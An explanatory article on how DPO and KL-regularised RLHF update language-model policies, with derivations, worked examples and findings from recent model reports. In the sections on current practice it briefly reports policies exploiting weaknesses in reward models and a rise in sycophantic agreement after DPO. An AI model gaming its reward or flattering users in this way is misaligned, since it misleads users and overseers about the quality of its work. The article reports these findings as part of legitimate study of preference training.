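# DPO and KL-regularised policy updates: what their preference data must identify

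## Policies, preference comparisons and identification

Preference training is a late stage in building a language-model assistant. A developer starts with a model that already writes fluent text, collects judgements about which of two answers to the same request is better, and adjusts the model to make the better kind of answer more likely. The two standard methods are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimisation (DPO). In RLHF, the developer first fits a second model that scores answers, then trains the language model to earn high scores, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. DPO skips the scoring model and fits the language model directly to the judgements. In theory, both methods lead to the same final model. Whether the judgements are enough to determine that model depends largely on which pairs of answers people compared.

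### Policies and preference records

The text that a user sends is the prompt, written $x$, and the text that comes back is the response, $y$. A language model writes a response one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, with a probability for every token it might write next. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response gives the probability of the whole response:

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_t \pi(y_t\mid y_{<t},\,x)$$

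Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, call $\pi$ the language model policy. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing actions. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, treat the text so far as the state, the next token as the action, and the text with that token added as the new state. A paragraph of advice has no built-in score, unlike a game of Go, which has a winner, so developers have to construct the reward from data. For most purposes here, it is simpler to think of a policy as choosing one whole response from a very large set of possible responses.

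Training starts from a frozen copy of the model, the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. This is usually the model after supervised fine-tuning, or training on examples of good responses. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) describes the standard procedure, in which this fine-tuned model generates two responses to each prompt and a human labeller picks one. Each comparison produces a preference record $(x, y_w, y_l)$, which contains the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected response.

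Suppose the prompt is "Explain to a six-year-old why the sky is blue." One response is two sentences about sunlight bouncing around in the air, with blue light bouncing the most. The other derives the scattering formula. The labeller picks the first. The record then contains the prompt, the two responses and which one the labeller chose. It doesn't contain a score for either response, any indication of whether the choice was close, or any information about a third response that the labeller never saw.

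### Measuring distance from the reference

KL divergence is the usual measure of how far a policy has moved from its reference. For one prompt it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B. The reference gives each a probability of 0.5, and training moves the policy to 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B. The divergence is $0.9\ln 1.8+0.1\ln 0.2$, or about 0.37. Swapping the two policies gives $0.5\ln(0.5/0.9)+0.5\ln(0.5/0.1)$, or about 0.51, so we have to state the direction. "Reverse KL" here always means the form in the display, which averages over the new policy's own responses. RLHF multiplies it by a weight $\beta$ and subtracts the result from the reward, so a larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the reference.

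The direction of the KL divergence also determines which policies the penalty rules out. Reverse KL is only $\ln 2$, about 0.69, if the policy drops B altogether, but it is infinite if the policy can produce a response to which the reference gives probability zero. A reverse-KL penalty therefore confines the new policy to the reference's support, the set of responses to which the reference gives positive probability, but lets it drop some of those responses.

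Nobody can compute the sum for a real prompt because there are too many possible responses. But the sum is an average under $\pi$, so a developer can estimate it by sampling responses from the current policy and averaging the log-ratio $\ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. In the example, nine samples in ten are A, with a log-ratio of 0.59, and one in ten is B, with −1.61, so the average is 0.37. Samples from the reference would be half A and half B, and the unweighted average of the same log-ratios would be −0.51, which has the wrong sign. Reweighting old samples by the ratio of new to old probability corrects the average in principle, but it cannot account for responses that the old policy never produces, and the weights become erratic as the policies diverge.

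NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) is a large-scale example, although its fixed model is a specialist teacher that the model in training learns to imitate. The model in training generates a response, and the training code compares the two models' log-probabilities at every token. Data sampled from the model in training are on-policy. A fixed dataset from an earlier source is offline, and the original DPO uses only offline data.

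### From rewards to preferences

The link between a reward and a labeller's choice is nearly always the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that every response has a reward $r(x,y)$ and that the log-odds of preferring one response to another equal the difference of their rewards:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. A reward difference of $\ln 3$, about 1.10, means odds of three to one, so labellers prefer the better response 75% of the time. A difference of $\ln 9$ means 90%, and equal rewards mean 50%. Only the difference enters the formula. Rewards of $\ln 3$ and 0 produce 75%, and so do rewards of $10+\ln 3$ and 10.

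The 75% describes labellers' choices, not how often a trained model should write the better response. That frequency also depends on $\beta$ and the reference policy, and the derivation of the two updates shows exactly how. The preference model also makes a strong assumption about people, which is that the same reward function underlies the labels of all labellers.

### Identification, estimation and optimisation

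Econometricians use the term "identification" for the question of what such labels can determine. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, describes it as the question of whether data can distinguish the true model from alternatives that would produce the same observations. A quantity is identified if unlimited data of the given kind would leave only one possible value for it. The closest precedent is discrete choice, the part of econometrics that infers what people value from the options they pick. Its logit model for two options is the same as the Bradley-Terry formula, and Rawat traces a line from Daniel McFadden's logit work of the 1970s to DPO. In such a model, we can infer from commuters' choices between bus and car how much more they value the car. But adding the same amount to the value of both would leave every choice unchanged, so no survey of choices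 can recover the value of either one alone.

Rawat gives a small example in which an operator can keep or replace an engine. At low mileage, the true rewards are 1.0 for keeping it and −0.5 for replacing it. Applying DPO's formula to the optimal policy recovers rewards of 0.239 and −1.261. The difference of 1.5 is correct, but both rewards are 0.761 too low. At high mileage, both are 0.101 too high. These errors don't matter for preference training, because adding a constant to every reward for a prompt does not change the optimal policy, but other gaps in the data are more harmful.

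Reinforcement-learning researchers have traditionally had less reason than econometricians to worry about identification, because a researcher with a simulator can generate any missing observations. Rawat calls this "simulator omnipotence". A developer with a fixed set of preference records, like an econometrician, cannot generate the missing observations.

Suppose a prompt has three responses, A, B and C, and labellers compare A with B a million times but never see C. If 75% of the labels favour A, the reward difference between A and B is very close to $\ln 3$. The difference between A and C is unidentified. It could be anything, and more labels comparing A with B would not narrow it. In the prompt's comparison graph, which has a point for each response and an edge between any two that labellers compared, C has no edges. Identifying the difference between A and C requires a comparison that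 involves C or an assumption that ties C's reward to the others.

Estimation error depends on the number of labels. With 100 labels on A and B, 75 of them for A, the standard error of the estimated reward difference is $1/\sqrt{100\times 0.75\times 0.25}$, about 0.23, so the data are compatible with values from roughly 0.65 to 1.55. Ten thousand labels would cut the error to 0.023. Four labels provide very little evidence, since labellers with no preference would still favour A at least three times out of four in 31% of cases. The difference is identified at all three sample sizes, so more labels of the same kind will resolve the remaining uncertainty.

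Training may not reach the policy that the data and the loss pick out. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of fully open language models, describes running DPO at a range of learning rates to find the best one, a search that would be pointless if the data and the loss alone decided the outcome. Developers also stop training early. *Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium Technical Report* (2026) describes ending preference training when evaluation scores levelled off, which is sensible but doesn't guarantee that the loss had reached a minimum.

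People often confuse these questions, partly because the symptom can be the same. A model that keeps producing a bad response may have had no comparison involving that response, too few labels on it, or a training run that went wrong. *ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on learning how strong preferences are, separates two of the questions in its account of the classical theory: Bradley-Terry rewards are identifiable up to an additive constant under a condition on how the comparisons link up, and the estimates are consistent (they converge on the truth) given sufficient data. The theoretical equivalence of RLHF and DPO means only that the two methods have the same target. It doesn't establish whether the data determine that target or whether training reaches it.

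### How the methods developed

Statistical models of paired comparison are much older than language models. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) lists the classical sources as Thurstone in 1927, Bradley and Terry in 1952, Luce in 1959 and Plackett in 1975. The modern use in reinforcement learning dates from 2017, when Paul Christiano and colleagues showed that comparisons could train agents without a hand-written reward function. Daniel Ziegler and colleagues applied reward learning and reinforcement-learning fine-tuning to language models in 2019. In 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues set out the pipeline that became standard: supervised fine-tuning, then a reward model fitted to comparisons, then reinforcement learning against it with a KL penalty.

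As Rafailov and colleagues explain, the KL penalty keeps the policy near the reference, where the reward model's scores are reliable. A reward model is accurate only on text resembling what it was fitted to, and optimising a policy for high scores will lead it to produce text on which the reward model is wrong. The penalty also preserves variety, since without it the policy may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

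By 2023 the main complaint about RLHF was that it was fragile and took a lot of compute. It involves several large models and requires fresh samples throughout training. Rafailov and colleagues showed that, under the Bradley-Terry model and the KL-penalised objective, a change of variables turns the problem into a classification loss on the preference records. They tested the resulting method, DPO, on sentiment control, summarisation and single-turn dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, and found it at least as good as RLHF with PPO, then the standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) presents RLHF and DPO together as mathematically connected uses of the same labels.

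### Where developers use them now

Both kinds of update are still used, often to train the same model. According to *WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect training data, current recipes typically combine supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning often doesn't involve preferences, and may instead use verifiable rewards, where a program checks a mathematical answer or runs the code.

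*Olmo 3* follows that order and reports scores after each stage. For the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, the score on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, rose from 66.2 after supervised fine-tuning to 70.7 after DPO and 72.5 after reinforcement learning. On IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, DPO lowered the score from 83.9 to 80.6 before reinforcement learning raised it to 89.0. *Olmo 3* also reports that reinforcement learning achieved more after DPO than directly after supervised fine-tuning.

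A "preference" label need not record a judgement between two responses. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes how the Olmo team made 125,000 of its pairs by taking the preferred response from a 32-billion-parameter model and the rejected one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model, so model size determined the order in advance. If a single reward explains these labels, it is something like resemblance to the larger model. In the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the rate of sycophantic agreement (going along with the user when it is unwarranted) more than doubled after DPO. Training only on these pairs produced a higher rate than training only on pairs that a GPT model had judged, which suggests that the way the team built the pairs was at least part of the cause.

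Offline DPO can be a small step. *Limite 1B* (2026) describes a single pass of 140 updates with 128 pairs each, or about 18,000 pairs. Its $\beta$ of 5 corresponds to an ordinary $\beta$ of 0.05 for a response of 100 tokens, because the method averages the log-ratio over the tokens of each response.

Other developers have moved DPO on-policy. For *Ministral 3* (2026), a family of models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, the current policy generates two responses to each prompt, and a reward model estimates the probability that each is better. The loss uses that probability instead of a hard label, and a response stuck in an endless loop is automatically treated as the worse one. The team reports significantly better alignment with human preferences than with offline DPO, and also uses online DPO as the last training stage for its reasoning models. *Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium Technical Report* describes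 a similar procedure, after which the rate of endless responses had fallen to 3.8%.

*Rufus-Air* (2026) considered DPO for open-ended questions but chose reinforcement learning against a reward model, so that the reward would apply to the policy's own responses rather than to a fixed dataset. This changes which responses are scored, but the scores still come from an existing open reward model and are only as good as the data used to train it.

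NVIDIA's Nemotron models also rely on RLHF, but they use generative reward models, which are language models that reason about the responses before scoring them. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) cites evidence that these generalise better than Bradley-Terry reward models. Policies can still game their scores, and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* reports that larger policies increasingly exploit weaknesses in the reward model, which led the team to build a larger reward model.

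These reports also differ in which responses they compare. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), the reward model compares every pair of sampled responses to a prompt. For the chat specialist in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA replaced an earlier cyclical scheme with one that compares each response to a single fixed response from another company's model, so the comparison graph is a star. The released Nemotron 3.5 Super then learns from that specialist by distillation, with the same reverse KL on its own responses.

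Some current reinforcement learning omits the KL penalty. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) reports five training runs without a KL term. In the tool-use run, the reward came mainly from the share of required criteria that the model met, which checks the work more directly than a reward model fitted to comparisons does.

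## How KL-regularised reinforcement learning and DPO update a policy

A KL penalty makes the best policy for a given reward spread its probability over many responses to each prompt, instead of always producing the highest-scoring one. An exact formula gives the probability of each response under this policy. RLHF approaches the policy by sampling responses, scoring them and making the high-scoring ones more likely. DPO uses the formula to turn preference records into a training loss.

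### The objective and its solution

Both methods start from the same objective, the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the reverse KL divergence from the reference policy:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_x$ is an average over prompts. If the policy can set its probabilities for each prompt separately, it is enough to solve the problem for one prompt. Dropping $x$ from the notation and writing out the KL divergence gives

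$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\Big[r(y)-\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\Big]=-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

The second step rewrites $r(y)$ as $\beta\ln e^{r(y)/\beta}$ and moves it inside the logarithm. The result looks like a KL divergence, except that the quantities $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$ don't add up to one. Dividing each of them by their sum, $Z$, produces a proper probability distribution:

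$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

In terms of this distribution, the objective for one prompt is

$$J(\pi)=\beta\ln Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

$Z$ doesn't depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same. So $\pi^*$ is the unique best policy, and its value is $\beta\ln Z$. Rafailov and colleagues prove the formula in the same way and credit it to earlier work.

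The optimal policy's probability for each response is therefore the reference probability multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. This has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the prior. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* argues for this interpretation because maximising reward alone makes the model's responses less varied.

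Suppose the reference policy has three possible answers to the six-year-old's question about the sky. A derives the scattering formula, B is a paragraph about wavelengths, and C is the two sentences about sunlight bouncing around in the air. The reference policy assigns them probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their rewards are 0, $\ln 2$ and $\ln 4$. With $\beta=1$, multiplying the probabilities by 1, 2 and 4 gives 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8. Dividing by their sum, $Z=1.9$, gives an optimal policy of about (0.263, 0.316, 0.421). Halving $\beta$ squares the multipliers to 1, 4 and 16, and the optimal policy becomes about (0.102, 0.245, 0.653).

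B is better than A in both cases, but its probability rises from 0.3 to 0.316 with $\beta=1$ and falls to 0.245 with $\beta=0.5$. Probabilities must sum to one, and at the lower $\beta$ C's probability rises so much that B's falls along with A's. A fall in the probability of a response that labellers preferred therefore doesn't by itself mean that training went wrong.

The formula also settles how often the trained model should write the better of two responses. Taking the ratio of two optimal probabilities cancels $Z$:

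$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\;\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)}{\beta}\Big)$$

If labellers prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ 75% of the time, the reward difference is $\ln 3$, and the policy's odds of writing $y_1$ over $y_2$ grow by a factor of $3^{1/\beta}$. Starting from equal odds, a policy trained with $\beta=1$ writes $y_1$ 75% of the time, as often as labellers choose it. With $\beta=0.5$, it writes $y_1$ 90% of the time. With $\beta=0.1$, the factor is $3^{10}$, or 59,049, and the policy hardly ever writes $y_2$, although a quarter of the labels favoured it.

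### The cost of missing the optimum

Rearranging the objective gives the regret of any policy, which is how far its value falls short of the best possible:

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi)=\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

With several prompts, both sides are averages over the prompts. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023) prove this as a lemma in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* and base their analysis of offline training on it.

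With $\beta=1$, the best value in the example is $\ln 1.9$, about 0.642. The reference policy has no KL penalty and an expected reward of 0.485, so leaving the model untrained has a regret of 0.157. A policy that always writes C has the highest possible expected reward, 1.386, but its KL divergence is $\ln 5$, about 1.609. Its value is therefore −0.223 and its regret is 0.865, which is worse than not training at all.

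The divergence in the regret identity is an average over responses sampled from $\pi$, so regret is largest when $\pi$ gives a lot of probability to responses that $\pi^*$ almost never produces, and comparatively small when it neglects some good ones. The identity holds for whichever reward is in the objective, so if that reward comes from a fitted model, a policy can have zero regret under the model's scores and still do badly under the reward that generated the labels.

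### Fitting the reward model

The first stage of RLHF fits a reward model $r_\phi$, where $\phi$ stands for its adjustable parameters, by minimising a logistic loss on the preference records:

$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi)=-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\ln\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

The sigmoid is the Bradley-Terry probability of the labeller's choice, so minimising the loss makes the recorded choices as probable as possible. The reward model is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with a new output layer that produces one number.

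Developers have varied the form of the comparisons. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, showed labellers four continuations and asked for the best one, since a labeller who has already read the prompt can compare extra options with little extra effort. Their loss is the four-option version of the formula above. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, had labellers rank between four and nine responses, and trained on every pair in each ranking. The comparison graph for each prompt therefore has an edge between every two ranked responses, which makes 36 edges for nine responses.

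The scale of the fitted rewards affects $\pi^*$, although their level does not. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving $\beta$. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their reward model to have mean 0 and variance 1 on samples from the starting model. In the sky example, the rewards have a standard deviation of 0.54 under the reference policy, so dividing them by 0.54 and using $\beta=1$ gives the same policy as the original rewards with $\beta=0.54$. A $\beta$ from an RLHF run with normalised rewards is therefore not directly comparable with a $\beta$ from DPO, which has no separate reward-rescaling step.

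### Sampling and policy gradients

The second stage needs an algorithm because nobody can compute $Z$ for a real prompt, which would require summing over every possible response. Instead, the training code repeatedly samples responses to a batch of prompts from the current policy, scores them with the reward model, subtracts a penalty from each score, and updates the policy to make responses with high net scores more likely.

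The net score of a response is

$$R(x,y)=r_\phi(x,y)-\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Ziegler and colleagues used this form in 2019. In their style tasks, the penalty helped define the task as well as serving as a safeguard. Labellers judged only whether a continuation was positive or descriptive, so the team relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. They found that runs with the same $\beta$ could end at quite different KL divergences from the reference, so in some experiments they adjusted $\beta$ during training to reach a chosen divergence.

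Averaging $R$ over the policy's own responses gives $J$, so the update should follow the gradient of that average. The difficulty is that $\pi$ appears twice, once in the sampling and once inside $R$. By the product rule, and because $\nabla\pi=\pi\,\nabla\ln\pi$,

$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[R(x,y)\,\nabla\ln\pi(y\mid x)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\nabla\ln\pi(y\mid x)\big]$$

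The last average is $\sum_y\nabla\pi(y\mid x)$, which is zero because it is the gradient of a sum that always equals one. The code can therefore treat $R$ as a fixed number attached to each sample. For the same reason, it can subtract from $R$ any baseline $b$ that does not depend on the sampled response, which leaves the average update unchanged but can reduce its variance. This policy-gradient method is called REINFORCE.

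Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, recommend a version called RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), in which each sample's baseline is the average net score of the other samples for the same prompt. Suppose the untrained policy answers the sky question four times and writes A, A, B and C. The log-ratios are still zero, so the net scores are 0, 0, 0.69 and 1.39. C's baseline is the average of the other three scores, 0.23, so C is 1.16 above it. B is 0.23 above its baseline, and each A is 0.69 below. The update raises the probability of C strongly and of B slightly.

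With many samples, the update approaches the exact gradient. Suppose the policy has one adjustable number, or logit, for each response, and its probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the logits. The gradient for a response is then its probability times the difference between its net score and the average net score. At the reference policy, the gradients are −0.243, 0.062 and 0.180. Adding these to the logits moves the policy from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) to about (0.412, 0.336, 0.252) and raises its value from 0.485 to 0.565. Training stops changing the policy, on average, once every response has the same net score. At $\pi^*$ that score is 0.642 for all three, because the penalties offset the differences in reward.

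Ziegler et al. and Ouyang et al. used PPO, which treats each token as a separate action. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the reward model's score usually arrives at the end of the response, while the KL penalty is spread over the tokens. PPO also trains a critic, a model that predicts the score to come from a partial response. It uses clipping to limit how far one round of updates can move any token's probability from its value under a recent copy of the policy, while the KL penalty restricts the policy's total distance from the fixed reference.

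Ahmadian and colleagues argue that most of PPO's components are unnecessary when training starts from a good language model. In their PPO runs, the clip took effect less than 5% of the time, and removing it made no meaningful difference. Plain policy gradients beat PPO by 3.2% to 20.3% in win rate, depending on the dataset and the model, and RLOO beat both PPO and DPO.

### Two ways of adding the penalty

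Whether the second average vanishes depends on where the code puts the penalty. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) studied two ways of estimating the KL divergence from samples and two places to put the estimate. They found that, of the four combinations, only the one used above, with the log-ratio as part of the reward, gives the right gradient on average.

Putting the same log-ratio directly into the loss, and letting the software differentiate it, gives exactly the term that averages to zero. The penalty then adds noise but no restraint. A more common choice, popularised by GRPO, an algorithm for training reasoning models, puts a different estimate in the loss:

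$$\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi}-1-\ln\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi}$$

This has the same average as the log-ratio and less variance, but its gradient is wrong. For single-token responses, the average gradient of this term is that of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, the divergence in the opposite direction. In the sky example with $\beta=1$, training would settle at about (0.27, 0.27, 0.46) instead of (0.26, 0.32, 0.42), so B would lose probability when it should gain some.

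Shah and colleagues trained two models, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 8 billion, on mathematics problems whose answers were checked by a program. Putting the log-ratio in the loss made some runs unstable, and putting the GRPO estimate in the reward led to collapse. The GRPO arrangement was stable, but the version with the correct gradient produced better models, on mathematics and on college science questions outside the training task. So a developer who reports a "KL-regularised" run may not be optimising $J$, and then there is no reason to expect the run to produce $\pi^*$, even with perfect data.

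### From the solution to the DPO loss

DPO starts from the formula for $\pi^*$ and solves it for the reward. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\ln Z(x)$$

The first term on the right is easy to compute for any given response, since it needs only the probabilities that two models assign to it. The second is out of reach. But Bradley-Terry labels depend only on the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and $\beta\ln Z(x)$ is the same in both:

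$$r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}-\beta\ln\frac{\pi^*(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}$$

In the example with $\beta=1$, the log-ratios at the optimum are −0.642, 0.051 and 0.744. Each is 0.642 below the true reward, so consecutive log-ratios differ by $\ln 2$, just as the true rewards do.

Rafailov and colleagues then replace $\pi^*$ with the policy in training. Its implicit reward is $\hat r(x,y)=\beta\ln\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$, and putting that into the reward model's loss gives the DPO loss:

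$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi)=-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\ln\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w)-\hat r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

DPO is therefore a form of reward modelling in which the language model's parameters determine the reward, and the language model is itself the optimal policy for that reward. Fitting the reward also produces the policy, so no second stage of reinforcement learning is needed.

The gradient of the loss is

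$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_l)-\hat r(x,y_w)\big)\big(\nabla\ln\pi(y_w\mid x)-\nabla\ln\pi(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Each gradient descent step raises the log-probability of the preferred response relative to that of the rejected one. The sigmoid factor weights each record by the probability, under the implicit reward, that the rejected response is preferred. This weight is 0.5 at the start, when the policy and reference are the same. It is 0.8 if the implicit reward of the rejected response is higher by $\ln 4$, and 0.2 if that of the preferred response is higher by the same amount. Rafailov and colleagues found that removing this weighting can cause the model to degenerate.

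$\beta$ scales the step from outside the average, but its effect inside the sigmoid matters more. Lowering the weight from 0.5 to 0.2 requires an implicit reward difference of $\ln 4$. With $\beta=1$, the odds of the preferred response must be four times what they were under the reference. With $\beta=0.1$, they must be $4^{10}$, or about a million, times as high. A small $\beta$ therefore lets DPO move the policy much further from the reference before the weight falls this far, just as a small $\beta$ in reinforcement learning weakens the penalty for moving away from the reference.

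The DPO loss does not depend on the probability of a response on its own. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) stress in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* that DPO orders two responses by how much the probability of each has changed relative to the reference policy. A policy can order a pair correctly in this sense and still generate the rejected response more often than the preferred one. Both responses can also become less likely while the ordering improves.

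### Both methods on the same example

Suppose labellers compare A with B, B with C, and A with C equally often and follow the Bradley-Terry model. They prefer B to A two times in three, C to B two times in three, and C to A four times in five. A reward model that exactly fits these frequencies recovers the rewards up to a constant, and the policy-gradient stage then moves the policy towards $\pi^*$ as described above.

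For DPO, the same frequencies determine the pushes on the three logits. The initial policy gives every pair a predicted preference of 0.5. The labelled frequency exceeds this by 0.3 for C over A, and by about 0.17 for both B over A and C over B. Adding up these differences for each logit and averaging over the three pairs gives a push of −0.156 on A, 0.156 on C and zero on B, whose wins against A balance its losses to C.

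| Policy | A | B | C | Expected reward | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.485 | 0 |
| One policy-gradient step, β = 1 | 0.412 | 0.336 | 0.252 | 0.582 | 0.016 |
| One DPO step, β = 1 | 0.445 | 0.312 | 0.243 | 0.553 | 0.008 |
| Optimum, β = 2 | 0.378 | 0.320 | 0.302 | 0.641 | 0.040 |
| Optimum, β = 1 | 0.263 | 0.316 | 0.421 | 0.803 | 0.161 |
| Optimum, β = 0.5 | 0.102 | 0.245 | 0.653 | 1.075 | 0.561 |

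The first steps differ because the policy-gradient step weights each response by how often the policy generates it, while the DPO step depends on how often labellers saw each pair. If training stops early, the two methods will generally produce different policies.

KL-regularised reinforcement learning and DPO both stop at the same policy, $\pi^*$. DPO stops, on average, when the updates from opposing records cancel. At $\pi^*$, records in which C beat A make up 80% of the labels on that pair and have a weight of 0.2, while records in which A beat C make up 20% and have a weight of 0.8, so the products are equal. If every pair has only one label, there are no opposing records to cancel the updates, and the loss keeps falling as the gap widens. This problem motivated a variant called IPO (identity preference optimisation).

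The DPO loss starts at $\ln 2$, about 0.693, and falls only to 0.591 at the optimum, because labellers who choose with these probabilities are partly unpredictable. For this population, a training loss much lower than 0.591 would show that the policy was fitting chance variation in a finite sample.

### When both methods reach the optimal policy

Under the Bradley-Terry model, DPO and KL-regularised reinforcement learning share the optimum $\pi^*$. For one pair, let $p$ be the true probability that labellers prefer the first response and $q$ the probability that the policy's implicit reward predicts. The average loss on the pair is $-p\ln q-(1-p)\ln(1-q)$, which is lowest only at $q=p$. Since $\pi^*$ gives $q=p$ on every pair, no policy can have a lower loss. Any other policy with the same loss must have the same implicit reward differences on every pair. Its probabilities are therefore those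 of $\pi^*$ times a constant, and the constant must be one because both sets of probabilities sum to one.

Wills and colleagues prove the general version of the first step. Among all functions that assign a number to a pair of responses, only those that equal the true log-odds of preference on almost every pair from the data distribution minimise the population loss. They also show that if the loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum, the accuracy with which the policy orders pairs, relative to the reference, is within $\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$ of the best possible. For a loss 0.005 above the minimum, this bound allows accuracy to be up to ten percentage points below the best possible.

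The result that both methods reach $\pi^*$ rests on four premises about the data and the models:

- One reward lies behind all the labels, and the Bradley-Terry model turns its differences into preference probabilities.
- The policy class contains $\pi^*$. For RLHF, the reward-model class must also contain the true reward, up to a constant for each prompt.
- For each prompt, the comparisons link every response that the reference can produce. Comparing every pair is more than enough. In the example, dropping the comparisons of A with C would leave the optimum unchanged, since the differences A–B and B–C add up to A–C.
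- There are unlimited labels, so the share of labels favouring each response in a compared pair equals the true probability.

Both methods must also use the same $\beta$ and the same reference, keep the reward on its Bradley-Terry scale and find the optimum of their losses. Rafailov and colleagues add that the reference must give every response a positive probability, because the log-ratio is otherwise undefined. Xiong and colleagues state informally that DPO needs an infinite dataset covering the whole space of prompts and responses to converge to $\pi^*$.

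RLHF and DPO can agree under weaker conditions than they need to find the right policy. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that the two methods have the same optima if the reward models and the policies represent the same set of rewards, the relevant optimum lies inside the policy class, and the optimisation is exact. This holds however many labels there are and whichever responses they cover, because both methods maximise the same likelihood, and writing the reward in terms of a policy doesn't change which reward fits best. So agreement between an RLHF run and a DPO run is weak evidence that either has found the right policy, since both can make the same error if the labels are too few or miss some responses.

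Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that the equivalence also requires the optimal policy to produce the preferred response more often than the rejected one. This condition fails when the reference policy favours the rejected response too strongly relative to $(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))/\beta$. They say the two methods then optimise fundamentally different objectives.

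The sky example with $\beta=2$ violates their condition. The reference policy produces A much more often than C, and the optimal policy, (0.378, 0.320, 0.302), still gives the highest probability to A, the worst answer. Both methods have this optimum. RLHF stops there because a further shift towards C would increase the KL penalty by more than it increased the reward, and DPO stops there because the implicit reward differences match the labels. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF also ends up favouring the rejected response, and their formulas give the same optimum for RLHF. With unlimited Bradley-Terry labels, the two methods are therefore equivalent even when the condition fails. The condition determines whether a developer would want the shared optimum. Their remedy adds constraints that favour the preferred response, which changes the target for both methods.

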